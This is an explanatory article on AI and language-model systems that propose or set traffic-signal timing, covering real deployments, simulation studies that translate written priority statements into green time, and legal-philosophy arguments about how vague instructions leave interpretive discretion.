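# Who sets the plain-language priorities for AI that runs traffic signals and other public infrastructure

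## How traffic signals are run and where language models now take part

A longer green for one street at a junction means a longer red for another, so a traffic signal's settings determine who waits and for how long. Engineers have traditionally written these settings as numbers in a table, but since about 2025 some cities have let newer AI systems propose or calculate them. Researchers have also built systems that take an instruction in ordinary words, such as "prioritise the north-south direction". Such an instruction is a priority statement, which tells an AI system what to favour when it runs infrastructure. The two developments are easy to confuse because both are called AI traffic lights.

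### One junction

Where a north-south street crosses an east-west street in a country that drives on the right, some traffic movements would collide if they went together. Engineers therefore sort them into phases, which are groups of movements that get green at the same time. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common set of four phases in its simulations: north-south straight on, east-west straight on, and a left-turn phase for each street. Each green lasts 15 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red before the next phase starts. If the phases run in a fixed order, the signal serves all four once in 80 seconds, which is called the cycle.

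Delay is the extra time a person or vehicle spends because of the signal. A driver who reaches this junction just as the green ends waits 65 seconds, and one who arrives on an empty road during the green does not wait. If cars arrive evenly and queues clear at once, 65 out of every 80 cars miss the green and wait an average of 32.5 seconds, so the average delay across all cars is about 26 seconds.

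If the engineer adds 10 seconds to the north-south green, the cycle grows to 90 seconds. Average delay falls by about 3 seconds for drivers going straight on that street, but rises by about 5 seconds for people and vehicles on the cross street and for everyone turning left. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how many people are on each street and which of them the engineer counts.

A full timing plan sets the length of the cycle, the order of the phases and how green time is divided among them. When a street has several signals, the plan also sets the offsets, the lag between the start of green at one junction and the next. Good offsets produce a "green wave", in which a group of cars meets one green light after another. The signal controller, a device in a roadside cabinet, switches the lights according to the plan and enforces basic safety rules.

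### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, the controller repeats a plan that engineers worked out in advance, often with separate plans for the morning and evening peaks. Zou and colleagues describe the method as simple and stable, but inefficient when traffic changes. Most drivers have seen a long queue wait at a red light while the cross street has a green light and no traffic.

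Sensor-actuated control responds to pedestrian push-buttons and to vehicle detectors, typically wire loops under the road surface. The engineer sets a minimum and maximum green time for each phase. The controller extends the green between those limits while cars keep arriving and ends it when no more arrive. It can also skip a phase that nobody is waiting for.

Adaptive control recalculates signal timing from current traffic, at one junction or across a network. One well-known rule, max-pressure, gives the next green to the phase with the highest "pressure", a quantity computed from the queues in each direction. Other adaptive systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. At a junction, the program observes the queues, picks a phase, and receives a higher reward when delay falls or more cars get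 through. These controllers perform impressively in simulation, but Zou and colleagues report that they remain rare on the street because a controller tuned to one city transfers poorly to another and performs poorly during crashes and other incidents.

In North America and Australia, a city, county or state road agency usually owns and times the signals, and its engineers write the timing plans or pay consultants to do so. In Shanghai and Beijing, the traffic police run the signals. Retiming can be slow. Miovision, a Canadian traffic technology company, says signals are usually retimed every three to five years, at a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 per junction, in an announcement republished by ERTICO, a European association for transport technology. Miovision sells a faster alternative, so it has reason to stress the delay and cost, but a city facing them might want help.

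### Language models that advise engineers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers can give it traffic counts as text and get back an explanation, a recommendation or the name of the next signal phase. How much control the model has over the street depends on whether engineers treat its output as advice or the output sets the signal timing directly. An interpreting model also takes its aims from a priority statement and turns that statement into judgements, settings or actions.

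Miovision's assistant, Mateo, launched in April 2026, advises traffic officials. If drivers get stuck every afternoon at a junction because the left-turn green is too short, an official can ask Mateo why. The assistant examines the junction's data, diagnoses the fault and suggests a remedy, according to a Smart Cities Dive report published before the launch. A separate product, Signal Optimizer, produces the new timing plan with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate plans, recombines the better ones and repeats. Engineers then review the plan and send it to the controllers.

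Agencies can choose an objective for Signal Optimizer, such as less delay, smoother movement along a street or lower fuel consumption. This objective is a priority, but it is a setting in an optimisation program, and Miovision's announcement does not suggest that Mateo reads it from a free-text sentence. The company's headline figures, retiming up to 50 percent faster and diagnosis up to 90 percent faster, measure engineers' time. It does not report any effect on traffic or say how many cities use the products.

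Boston's work with Google also gives engineers suggestions. Southwest Research Institute, a US research organisation, has gone further in experiments, building a plain-language interface to traffic management software and giving the language models behind it tools that can perform actions as well as look things up.

### Models that write the timing

Traffic-R1, a small language model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), is the clearest documented case of a language model setting the timing of real signals. Its developers first rewarded it for matching the phase that human signal experts had approved in each of 3,000 traffic scenarios. They then trained it on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, with a reward based on queues and waiting time. It now runs on the traffic management platform of a large Chinese city, which the developers do not name, at 10 junctions serving more than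 55,000 vehicles a day.

The appendix to the earlier version of *Traffic-R1* (2026) describes a more limited role for the language model than the conference version's abstract, which says the model "manages signals" in production. For routine traffic, a separate forecasting program predicts the next day's flows from 30 days of records, and the language model drafts a timing plan from the forecast. The plan takes effect only after experts at the traffic authority review and approve it. The model adjusts signals live only during incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues call direct, fully online control infeasible in public infrastructure because of regulatory and safety mandates.

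A six-week test alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by the city's operators, and compared the weekday evening peaks. The average queue fell from 34.5 under manual control to 31.3 with Traffic-R1, or 9.3 percent. The maximum queue fell by 4.4 percent, and daily staff time fell from over two hours to a little over half an hour.

*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in this evidence. The trial report gives no unit for its queue figures, does not show that traffic demand was similar in the two sets of weeks, and includes no estimate of uncertainty. Each set covered about three weeks, so a few quiet evenings could explain much of the difference. The trial also compared the language model with human operators, so it does not show whether the model performs better than an ordinary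 adaptive system. The saving in staff time seems more reliable because it follows from how the work is organised.

Shanghai operates on a far larger scale. Its traffic police built the city's AI traffic management system themselves and in March 2025 began piloting what they call a "large model" for congestion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). In Chinese usage, that phrase often means a language model or something similar, but the published accounts do not describe the design, so this system may not be one.

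The training is better documented. The Shanghai journalist 杨 (2026) describes how police first gave the model general traffic knowledge and then had veteran officers correct it over 48 rounds of tuning. Early on, it misclassified brief stops to let pedestrians cross as congestion, an error that could lead a model to recommend the wrong fix. The police assembled more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles held up inside a junction, and after five rounds of retraining, the accuracy of the model's alerts for such cases rose from 84.4 to 96.7 percent.

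Three reports cover the system's growth through 2026: the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026); *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua (新华社); and 周's *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (2026), first printed in the newspaper Liberation Daily.

| Report | Junctions | Speed gain at junctions | Speed gain on key road sections | Speed gain in core areas | Source |
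|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 360 | 12.9% | not given | not given | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| July 2026 | over 1,200 | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12% | 新华社 |
| December 2026 | over 1,800 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 周 |

The figures for single junctions are hard to reconcile. If the first 1,200 junctions had stayed at a gain of 4.1 percent, the 600 or so that joined after July would have needed an average gain of more than 27 percent to bring the overall figure to 11.9. That is possible, but a change of baseline or measuring method seems more likely, although none of the three reports mentions one. The January figure also doesn't quite match the underlying speeds 杨 gives, 21.87 and 24.53 kilometres per hour, which amount to a rise of 12.2 percent. The speeds come from an outside navigation service, which makes them more credible. However, the reports describe no comparison group of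 junctions without the system, and average vehicle speed doesn't measure the effect on pedestrians.

Zhou Lulu, a deputy head in the Shanghai traffic police's technology unit, told Xinhua that the city's earlier model could make only fully automatic adjustments to the signals. The current version, which the police call an "agent", also proposes changes to lanes and to how signals are grouped across a district.

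In the Wujiaochang shopping district, the agent advised the police on congestion. It traced the problem largely to one junction, where the cycle lane was too narrow and the neighbouring signals were badly coordinated. It suggested widening the cycle lane and holding back right-turning cars when the queue of cyclists grew long. The police then drew up the signal plan, in which the next junction along starts to clear its northbound queue 12 seconds before the problem junction releases its traffic. Evening-peak alerts for conflicts between cars and cycles fell from more than 300 a day to between 20 and 30, 周 reports. Because the police adopted the agent's proposal, right-turning drivers now sometimes wait while delivery riders go.

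Beijing's largest reported use of signal agents is in Chaoyang district, where they covered 62 junctions by August 2026. The company Qianfang built the system under the guidance of the traffic police. The Beijing Daily article *"AI交警"上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five agents, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent looks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event and analyses their causes. The optimisation agent writes a timing plan, and the control agent sends it out. The article mentions no approval step for each plan, so the system as described controls signals more directly than the Traffic-R1 routine. The article also never calls the agents language models, and software agents don't have to be language models.

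Average delay at the main Chaoyang junctions fell by 15 percent or more. In off-peak hours, when a green wave is easiest to arrange, drivers on a round trip along Chaoyang Road, past 58 signals, now stop 7 or 8 times instead of 18 or 19. The Beijing News (新京报) commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) welcomed the project but warned that it relies heavily on sensors and network links, and that the city needs a plan for people to take over when these fail.

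In Haidian, another Beijing district, a "large model" adjusts signal timing at 13 junctions. 京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) describes this as the city's first use of such a model for signal control. It says travel has clearly improved but gives no figures.

### AI signals without a language model

Many "AI traffic lights" use no language model, as far as their operators' descriptions show. In San Anselmo, California, an AI controller has run one busy junction since August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best timing for either throughput or safety from a set of allowable plans. Time spent in traffic there fell by about 30 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). That is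 a larger drop than any of the Chinese averages, but it comes from one junction, and a town picks its worst junction for a pilot because that junction has the most room to improve.

The council of Moreton Bay, in Queensland, plans a trial at one junction in the suburb of Petrie. The system manages each traffic movement separately instead of using fixed phases, and it could favour particular road users, such as bus passengers or cyclists. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) scheduled installation for later in 2026, so it contains no results.

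In Beijing, the map company Amap estimates traffic from the phones of people using its navigation app and sends timing suggestions to the police for nearly 100 junctions. *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026) reports that average stopped time fell by 19.4 percent. These results are in the same range as those from Shanghai and Chaoyang. On present evidence, a city that only wants shorter queues has no clear reason to prefer a language model. A language model adds the ability to take instructions and context in words.

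### Written priorities on live signals

As of December 2026, no city is known to steer its live signals by a written priority statement. Mateo answers engineers' questions. Traffic-R1 drafts plans from forecasts, and its developers fixed its aims in training. In Shanghai and Beijing, the police and their contractors chose to have the systems reduce congestion. The published accounts do not mention anyone typing in a sentence about whom to favour, but they do not reproduce the models' instructions either, so an officer in a control centre could already be writing such sentences without outsiders knowing.

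Li and colleagues collected 127 reports on language models in transport operations, from January 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 97 rely on offline tests or simulation, and only one, Traffic-R1, describes a live pilot. They found no documented case of sustained routine operation. They searched a single index using English terms, so they could easily have missed police systems that are covered mainly in the Chinese press.

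Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard of evidence in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*. They found no controlled real-world test of a language-model system in signal control, though the systems they discuss under that topic do not include Traffic-R1. They would let language models interpret incidents and policies, suggest strategies and configure controllers within bounds. Until there is better evidence, they think timing, safe execution and fallback should stay with verified controllers and accountable operators.

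Language models are given more freedom in simulation. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026), for example, has a language model adjust a conventional controller after an unforeseen incident. Researchers have used written prompts to steer simulated signals.

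## How a written priority changes the signal timing

A signal controller works with phases and seconds, so a priority statement has to be translated into those terms before it can change a light. Researchers have tried four main methods. The language model can pick each phase itself, adjust the settings of a conventional controller, or write a timing plan. It can also compare stretches of simulated traffic and label the one that better fits the statement, and engineers can use those labels to train a separate controller. The method affects how soon a new priority statement takes effect and whether it produces a number that anyone could check.

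### Picking each phase

The most direct way for a written priority to change the signal timing is to have a language model control the lights. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version built for simulated junctions. Whenever the signal could switch, the software counted the queuing and approaching vehicles in each incoming lane. It gave the model these counts as text, along with a description of the junction, a list of the possible phases and some general advice about traffic. The model then reasoned through this information and chose the next phase.

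The advice to favour lanes with long queues and pay less attention to vehicles still far from the junction was already a priority statement. It favours the busier street and gives a lone driver on a side road low priority for a green light, even though it sounds neutral. Replacing it with a different sentence could change the very next signal phase.

A model's training can conflict with a new written priority, though. Lai and colleagues also trained a specialised model, LightGPT, using a separate program that scored its choices by their long-term effect on traffic, such as the length of future queues. A model trained this way may keep favouring short queues even if its prompt sets a different priority.

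More recent work such as *OracleTSC* (2026) keeps the basic design, in which the model receives the number of vehicles in each lane and returns a phase with an explanation. How well this works is less clear. Lai and colleagues found that their system beat nine conventional and learning-based methods, but *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team's similar approach performed far worse than max-pressure. *Virtual Traffic Police* also objects that language models respond too slowly for split-second phase changes and could give green time to a blocked road if they make things up.

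### Adjusting a conventional controller

*Virtual Traffic Police* leaves the second-by-second decisions to a conventional controller and has the language model change that controller's settings. One of the two controllers it uses is max-pressure, which multiplies the pressure of each movement by a weight before comparing the phases. Suppose the north-south phase has a pressure of 10 and the east-west phase has 14. With equal weights, east-west goes next. If the language model doubles the north-south weight, the totals become 20 and 14, and north-south goes instead.

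Each of these weights normally represents how fast vehicles can leave a lane during a green light, so the model should set the weight to zero when a crash blocks the lane. When an ambulance approaches, the model raises the lane's weight, and the controller then treats the lane as if it could carry more traffic than it can. An engineer who checked the settings later would find an odd capacity figure and no sign that it expressed a priority.

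The model works from an incident report giving the time, place and type of event, such as an ambulance that needs priority from west to east. It also receives a description of the junction, similar past reports and step-by-step reasoning instructions. In response to a second prompt, the model checks whether it changed the right lanes by the right amount. The system then stores the case and the verdict for use in similar incidents.

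The developers simulated an hour of the morning peak at one junction. Two of their four incidents involved priority, one for ambulances passing through and one for elderly pedestrians who walk at 0.7 metres per second, when the standard green time is based on a speed of 1.3. The simple prompt in the table contained only the junction description and the incident report. These results are for max-pressure control in heavy traffic.

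| Set-up | Ambulance delay, DeepSeek-V3 | Ambulance delay, ChatGPT-4o | Elderly crossings completed, DeepSeek-V3 | Elderly crossings completed, ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 97.6 s | 97.6 s | 30% | 30% |
| Simple prompt | 65.1 s | 71.5 s | 4% | 16% |
| Full system, first encounter | 5.2 s | 71.0 s | 84% | 98% |
| Full system, second encounter | 0 s | 6.3 s | 99% | 99% |

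The full system did very well by its second encounter with each incident. But when the simple prompt was used for the same incident, far fewer elderly people got across in time than with no language model at all. Most of the difference between the two setups came from instructions, stored cases and checks that the developers had built around the report, and an official who typed in a priority might never see them.

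The table also omits other road users from the ambulance and pedestrian tests. The developers measured only the ambulances' delay in the first and only the share of elderly people who finished crossing in the second. Both interventions presumably made some drivers wait longer, but the results do not show how many or for how long. The other two incidents, a crash and roadworks, do have figures for all vehicles. In heavy traffic after the crash, average delay under max-pressure fell from 306 to 232 seconds.

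*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model the even narrower job of turning an emergency instruction into a list of 16 zeros and ones, one for each combination of entry and exit at a four-way junction. The list goes to a controller trained beforehand, so a new instruction takes effect without retraining. If the language model fails, the list reverts to zeros and the controller keeps working from queues and waiting times.

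The list is so simple that it can express very little. It can mark a movement as urgent or not urgent, but not as slightly preferred, and it has no entry for a pedestrian crossing. The designers' own numerical weights determine how far an emergency outranks fairness between the approaches.

Some designs check the model's advice before it reaches the lights. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes a filter that shortens any green light that would exceed the maximum time and stops the system from skipping a phase that a pedestrian has requested. Shi calls the published results illustrative and says real simulation outputs should replace them, so they are not evidence that the design works.

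### Writing a timing plan

Engineers have to enter fixed-time plans by hand, often several for each junction. Wang and colleagues built Chat2SPaT to speed this up. An engineer might ask for 31 seconds for north-south through traffic, 24 for north-south left turns, 33 for east-west through traffic and 27 for east-west left turns. The language model turns this description into a structured record. Ordinary scripts then calculate when each light changes, look for movements that would collide, and check that pedestrians get a walk signal of at least 7 seconds.

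The scripts matter because the language models made some serious mistakes. When asked to time the pedestrian crossing on the north side of a junction, they sometimes paired it with northbound traffic, which drives over that crossing as it leaves the junction. They probably did this because both descriptions contain the word "north". Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by having the model write "default" and letting a script fill in the correct movement.

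In a test of four language models on 306 descriptions in English and Chinese, a plan counted as correct only if every light had the right colour in every second of the cycle. The best model, ChatGPT-4o, got 91.8 percent right overall, and the weakest, Qwen3-32B, got 86.1 percent. The best model's error rate of about one plan in twelve is too high for plans used without review, but it may be acceptable if an engineer checks each one.

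An engineer using Chat2SPaT has already decided whom to favour by choosing how many seconds each street gets. An instruction such as "prioritise the north-south direction" does not specify any seconds, so a person or another program would first have to work them out. Either way, anyone can read in the resulting plan how long each street gets, which makes this method the easiest to inspect.

### Training a controller from a model's judgements

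An engineer who trains a controller by reinforcement learning has to define its reward. If there are several goals, the engineer also has to choose their weights, for example by deciding how many grams of carbon one more vehicle through the junction is worth. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) avoid choosing these weights. They have a language model compare examples of traffic, and they learn the reward from its answers. A person writes the priority statement before training starts and takes no further part.

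A fixed prompt template gives the language model the role of traffic-flow supervisor, a list of objectives and an overall goal, which is the priority statement. Descriptions of two short segments of traffic follow. The model summarises each segment, compares them and outputs a label: 1 if the first serves the goal better, 2 if the second does, and 0 if the comparison is uncertain or shows no difference.

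The segments come from a simulated junction where the controller is learning by trial and error. Software records the traffic in five-second steps and turns the numbers into text. The text gives the current green phase, the traffic density in each lane, the queue lengths, and the number of vehicles that have just passed through.

Suppose that in the first segment the north-south queue clears while the east-west queue grows, and in the second the reverse happens. The model should answer 1 if the goal favours north-south traffic and 2 if it favours east-west. The traffic is the same in both cases, so the difference in the label comes only from the written goal.

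Labels alone cannot train a controller, which needs a reward at every step. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a small neural network, the reward model, to give each segment a score, r. They connect the scores to the labels with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/β))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and β sets how much a gap between them matters. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that the language model will choose the first segment. With β set to 1, a one-point lead for the first segment raises the chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the language model's labels as likely as possible. The reward model can then score traffic that the language model never compared.

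The controller is also a small network. It estimates how much reward will follow if each of the four phases goes next, and training teaches it to choose the phase with the highest estimate. As the controller improves, it produces new kinds of traffic, so the system collects more labels, updates the reward model and rescores all the old recordings.

Zhao and colleagues used gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2025, to produce about 20,000 labels in each training run. To get more out of each label, they trained three versions of the reward model and sent the language model the pairs on which the three disagreed most. The system discarded labels of 0, which made up 44 percent of the total on average, leaving about 11,000 usable comparisons.

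Discarding uncertain answers keeps the reward consistent, but it may also remove the close calls, where slightly longer waits on one street mean slightly shorter waits on the other. A priority statement most needs interpreting in these cases.

Each run reportedly cost 10 to 20 US cents for one to two million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is at most 100 tokens per label, fewer than the description of a single segment uses. The true cost was therefore probably higher, though it would still be trivial for a city.

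Once training ends, the controller runs without the language model, which avoids the model's slow responses. Engineers can also test the finished controller before it controls a real signal. But changing the written priority requires new labels and a new training run, so an official could not use this method to respond to a crash.

### How far the sentence moved the traffic

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on one four-way junction in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. In the first experiment, they asked for lower emissions with little or no loss of throughput. Throughput is the number of vehicles that get through the junction. For comparison, they trained a conventional controller on a weighted sum of throughput and emissions, trying nine weights and keeping the best.

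The two controllers achieved similar throughput. Traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second under the controller trained from the sentence, compared with 60 under the one with hand-picked weights. That is a good result for a method that needed no search for weights. However, a council could publish the hand-picked weights, 0.7 for throughput and 0.3 for emissions, and residents could dispute them. The learned reward has no such figures because the trade-off is spread across the parameters of a neural network.

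The second experiment set the two streets against each other. Every approach had the same demand, 400 vehicles an hour going straight on or turning right and 300 turning left. Zhao and colleagues trained five controllers with five different instructions, and when they asked for balance, each street got almost exactly half the throughput. They report these shares for the instructions that favoured north-south traffic:

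| Instruction | Reason given in the prompt | North-south share | Cross-traffic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise high north-south throughput | There are buses | 58% | 42% |
| Ensure high north-south throughput | There may be emergency vehicles | 77% | 23% |

The effect on cross-traffic was larger than the shares suggest. Equal numbers of vehicles arrived on the two streets, and the junction cannot pass more north-south vehicles than arrive. If north-south vehicles made up 77 percent of those that got through, at most 30 percent of the vehicles arriving on the cross street can have got through. Under "prioritise", that maximum is about 72 percent.

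At the stated demand, nearly 3,900 vehicles reach the cross street during a simulated run of 10,000 seconds. If the 77 percent share holds for a whole run, at least 2,700 of them are still waiting at the end. This estimate comes from the published shares, since Zhao and colleagues do not report waiting times for this experiment. Their set-up includes a minimum green time, but they mention no maximum red time for the cross street.

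The 77 percent figure came from thousands of separate comparisons. The person who wrote "ensure" did not specify a share, and the language model's output never included one, so the only way to find the figure was to train the controller and count the vehicles.

The instruction as a whole had a large effect, but the experiment cannot show how much of it came from changing "prioritise" to "ensure", because the reason changed along with the verb. Emergency vehicles are a stronger reason than buses, and the language model may have responded to that rather than to the word "ensure". A cleaner test would have used each verb with each reason.

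### Priorities with nothing to act on

The trained controller receives only the current green phase, whether the minimum green time has passed, and the vehicle density and queue in each lane. These inputs do not distinguish a bus or an ambulance from a car. Although the instructions referred to buses and emergency vehicles, the controller could only learn to favour a direction, which would delay the cross street just as much when no ambulance was coming.

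A sentence about pedestrians would have achieved even less. Suppose an official had written "give elderly people enough time to cross". The language model would have compared two descriptions that didn't mention pedestrians. It might have output 0 every time, and the system would have discarded those labels, or it might have chosen based on the car queues. Even perfect labels would not have helped much, because the controller had no input showing whether someone was waiting to cross.

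The experiments show how to avoid this. For the emissions test, Zhao and colleagues added a carbon figure to the descriptions. For its elderly pedestrian case, *Virtual Traffic Police* added pedestrian flows to the simulation and reported the event to the model. For a pedestrian priority to work, a city would need push-buttons or cameras to detect people, and its engineers would have to pass that information to both the language model and the controller. Whoever chooses the sensors and inputs therefore limits what any later priority statement can do.

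### An untested claim about safety

*C2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same general method on a larger scale. Software describes the traffic at a junction in a fixed format, a language model compares pairs of descriptions, and a reward model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. Once this stage is finished, the controllers train on a conventional reward based on traffic pressure plus the learned score, so only part of their reward comes from the language model's judgement.

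In simulations of Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, average travel time was 7 to 10 percent lower than with strong existing methods. Chen and colleagues also say that changing the prompt could, "in principle", produce controllers focused on either efficiency or safety. If that worked, a city could choose between the two by editing a sentence in the prompt.

The study did not test whether a city could steer the outcome by rewording the prompt. Its experiments used one fixed prompt template and a single score for traffic quality, and none of the published comparisons sets an efficiency prompt against a safety prompt. It leaves richer prompts and separate scores for efficiency, safety and energy to future work. The results therefore support only the claim that a language model's judgements can improve a controller's training. The evidence that rewording the prompt can steer the outcome is the experiment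 by Zhao and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues also measure "safety" narrowly, by how close vehicles come to rear-end collisions and how often drivers brake hard. Their descriptions don't include pedestrians, so a safety-focused controller might make driving smoother without protecting people on foot any better.

Although the system is built around a language model's judgement, part of its safety gain came from a fixed numerical rule that Chen and colleagues wrote themselves. The rule replaces the learned score with a penalty whenever vehicles get too close, brake too sharply or risk running a red light. When they removed it, travel times improved slightly but the rear-end measures became noticeably worse.

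### From simulation to the street

In simulation, Zhao and colleagues could repeat the same traffic demand under each instruction, which no trial on a real street could do. The shift from 50 to 77 percent must therefore come from the training and not from a change in traffic, such as a quiet week or a school holiday.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size on real streets. The simulation had only one junction, so drivers stuck on the cross street had no other route. In a city, some would turn off into residential streets, and the queue could back up through the previous junction. People may also start to ignore very long red lights. The simulated controller received exact counts for every lane, whereas real detectors fail and miscount.

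Evidence from outside simulation is scarce across the field. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 42 language-model systems for transport and put 14 in their most capable group, those that act on traffic and adjust later decisions based on the results. They found that 13 of the 14 had been tested in nothing more realistic than simulation. The exception was a self-driving system tested on real roads under controlled conditions. None of the 42 came with substantial evidence about how it fails.

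The language models in these experiments are also much less capable than current ones. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with lanes and might leave fewer pairs undecided. It would not make up for missing sensors. It might also interpret the same sentence differently, so a city that upgraded its model would have to measure the shares again.

Results can vary even with the same model and the same sentence. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) examined a related method in which the language model writes the reward function from a description of the task. The quality varied so much that the average attempt failed, and finding a good reward took several runs. Comparing pairs of segments may be more stable, but Zhao and colleagues report only one share per instruction, with no range across repeated runs. A city that trained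 a single controller from "prioritise the north-south direction" might get a share well above or below 58 percent, even at an identical junction.

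## What the wording leaves to the model

An official who writes "keep Main Street moving while keeping pedestrians safe" gives the model two goals but no signal timings. Even a model that follows the instruction faithfully must choose among several meanings, each of which divides green time differently. This room for choice is interpretive discretion. An error, by contrast, is a result that no reasonable meaning of the instruction supports.

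### Sixteen readings of one sentence

Suppose Main Street is 18 metres wide and runs north-south through the simple four-phase junction with an 80-second cycle. People cross it on foot during the 15-second green for east-west traffic. Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second can just cross in that time, but someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second needs 26 seconds.

| Open question | One reading and its timing | Another reading and its timing |
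|---|---|---|
| What counts as "moving"? | High average speed: add 10 seconds to Main Street's straight-on green | No long queues: add the 10 seconds wherever Main Street's queue is longest, perhaps in the left-turn lane |
| What counts as "safe"? | Few crashes: let people start walking a few seconds before cars may turn across their path | Time to cross: lengthen the east-west green from 15 to 26 seconds |
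| When does it apply? | Rush hour: favour Main Street then, and go back to equal greens afterwards | All day: even at night, keep Main Street green until someone arrives on the cross street or presses the button |
| Which goal yields? | Traffic: give slow walkers 26 seconds however long the queue on Main Street | Crossing time: give them 26 seconds only when the queue is short |

Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations, and an official could defend any of them as what the sentence meant. The choice among them affects traffic. For example, adding 11 seconds of crossing time lengthens the signal cycle to 91 seconds, which gives traffic going straight on Main Street 12 percent less green time over an hour.

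Traffic engineers don't agree on the first question either. Zhao and colleagues list earlier learning controllers whose designers rewarded them for short waiting times, short queues or low pressure. These measures can conflict. A single car that has waited five minutes adds little to the queue length but a lot to the waiting time.

### Telling discretion from error

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and models use a list of written principles to pick the better of two chatbot answers. A language model makes a similar choice when it picks the better of two traffic segments, so the paper's test also applies to traffic. If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, the principles settle the choice, and picking the other answer is arbitrary. If the principles conflict, someone has to use discretion. If no principle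 favours either answer, the list gives no guidance.

If one plan gives people 26 seconds to cross Main Street and shortens the queue there, while another gives them 8 seconds and lengthens the queue, a model that picks the second plan has made an error. If the plan with more crossing time also has the longer queue, the goals conflict, and either choice is within the model's discretion. If the plans differ only in how long buses wait on the cross street, the Main Street statement doesn't help choose between them.

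Someone has to judge what each principle favours. Buyl and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o for this, then measured how often various models made arbitrary choices. GPT-4o did so less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 16 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, largely because its choices were being compared with its own judgements. A city that let its interpreting model check its own readings would probably get a misleadingly good result too.

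### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Legal philosophers argued about this kind of choice before computers applied rules. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that people cannot settle the doubtful cases by logic, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

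The Main Street statement also has a core of clear cases. If 20 cars are queuing on Main Street and nobody is waiting to cross it, Main Street gets the green under every reading that applies at that hour. A person riding an electric scooter over the crossing is in the penumbra of "pedestrian", where it is unclear whether the word applies.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He asked whether Hart's rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but keeping it out would not make the park quieter or safer for people strolling there.

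In another of Fuller's examples, a law forbids sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, yet the law seems aimed at the second. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller had little quarrel with Hart's account of doubtful cases, but objected to the idea that language alone could settle the clear ones.

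A traffic signal can produce a case like Fuller's. If the town closes Main Street to cars for a market, a model that takes "moving" to mean vehicles could hold the green for an empty road while shoppers wait at the kerb. Officials can reduce this risk by writing the purpose into the statement, but doing so may itself shift the timing, as mentioning buses or emergency vehicles may have done in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

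### The case for vague wording and the case against

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, typically from a court. The Main Street statement is a standard, but it would be a rule if it were worded "Give people at least 26 seconds to cross Main Street."

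Standards handle unforeseen events better than rules do. The 26-second rule would delay an ambulance even when nobody is crossing, and it would give too little time to a person who needs 35 seconds. Vague wording also helps people agree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawmakers can vote for the same ambiguous text with different meanings in mind. Shopkeepers who want customers to arrive quickly and parents of schoolchildren could both support the Main Street statement.

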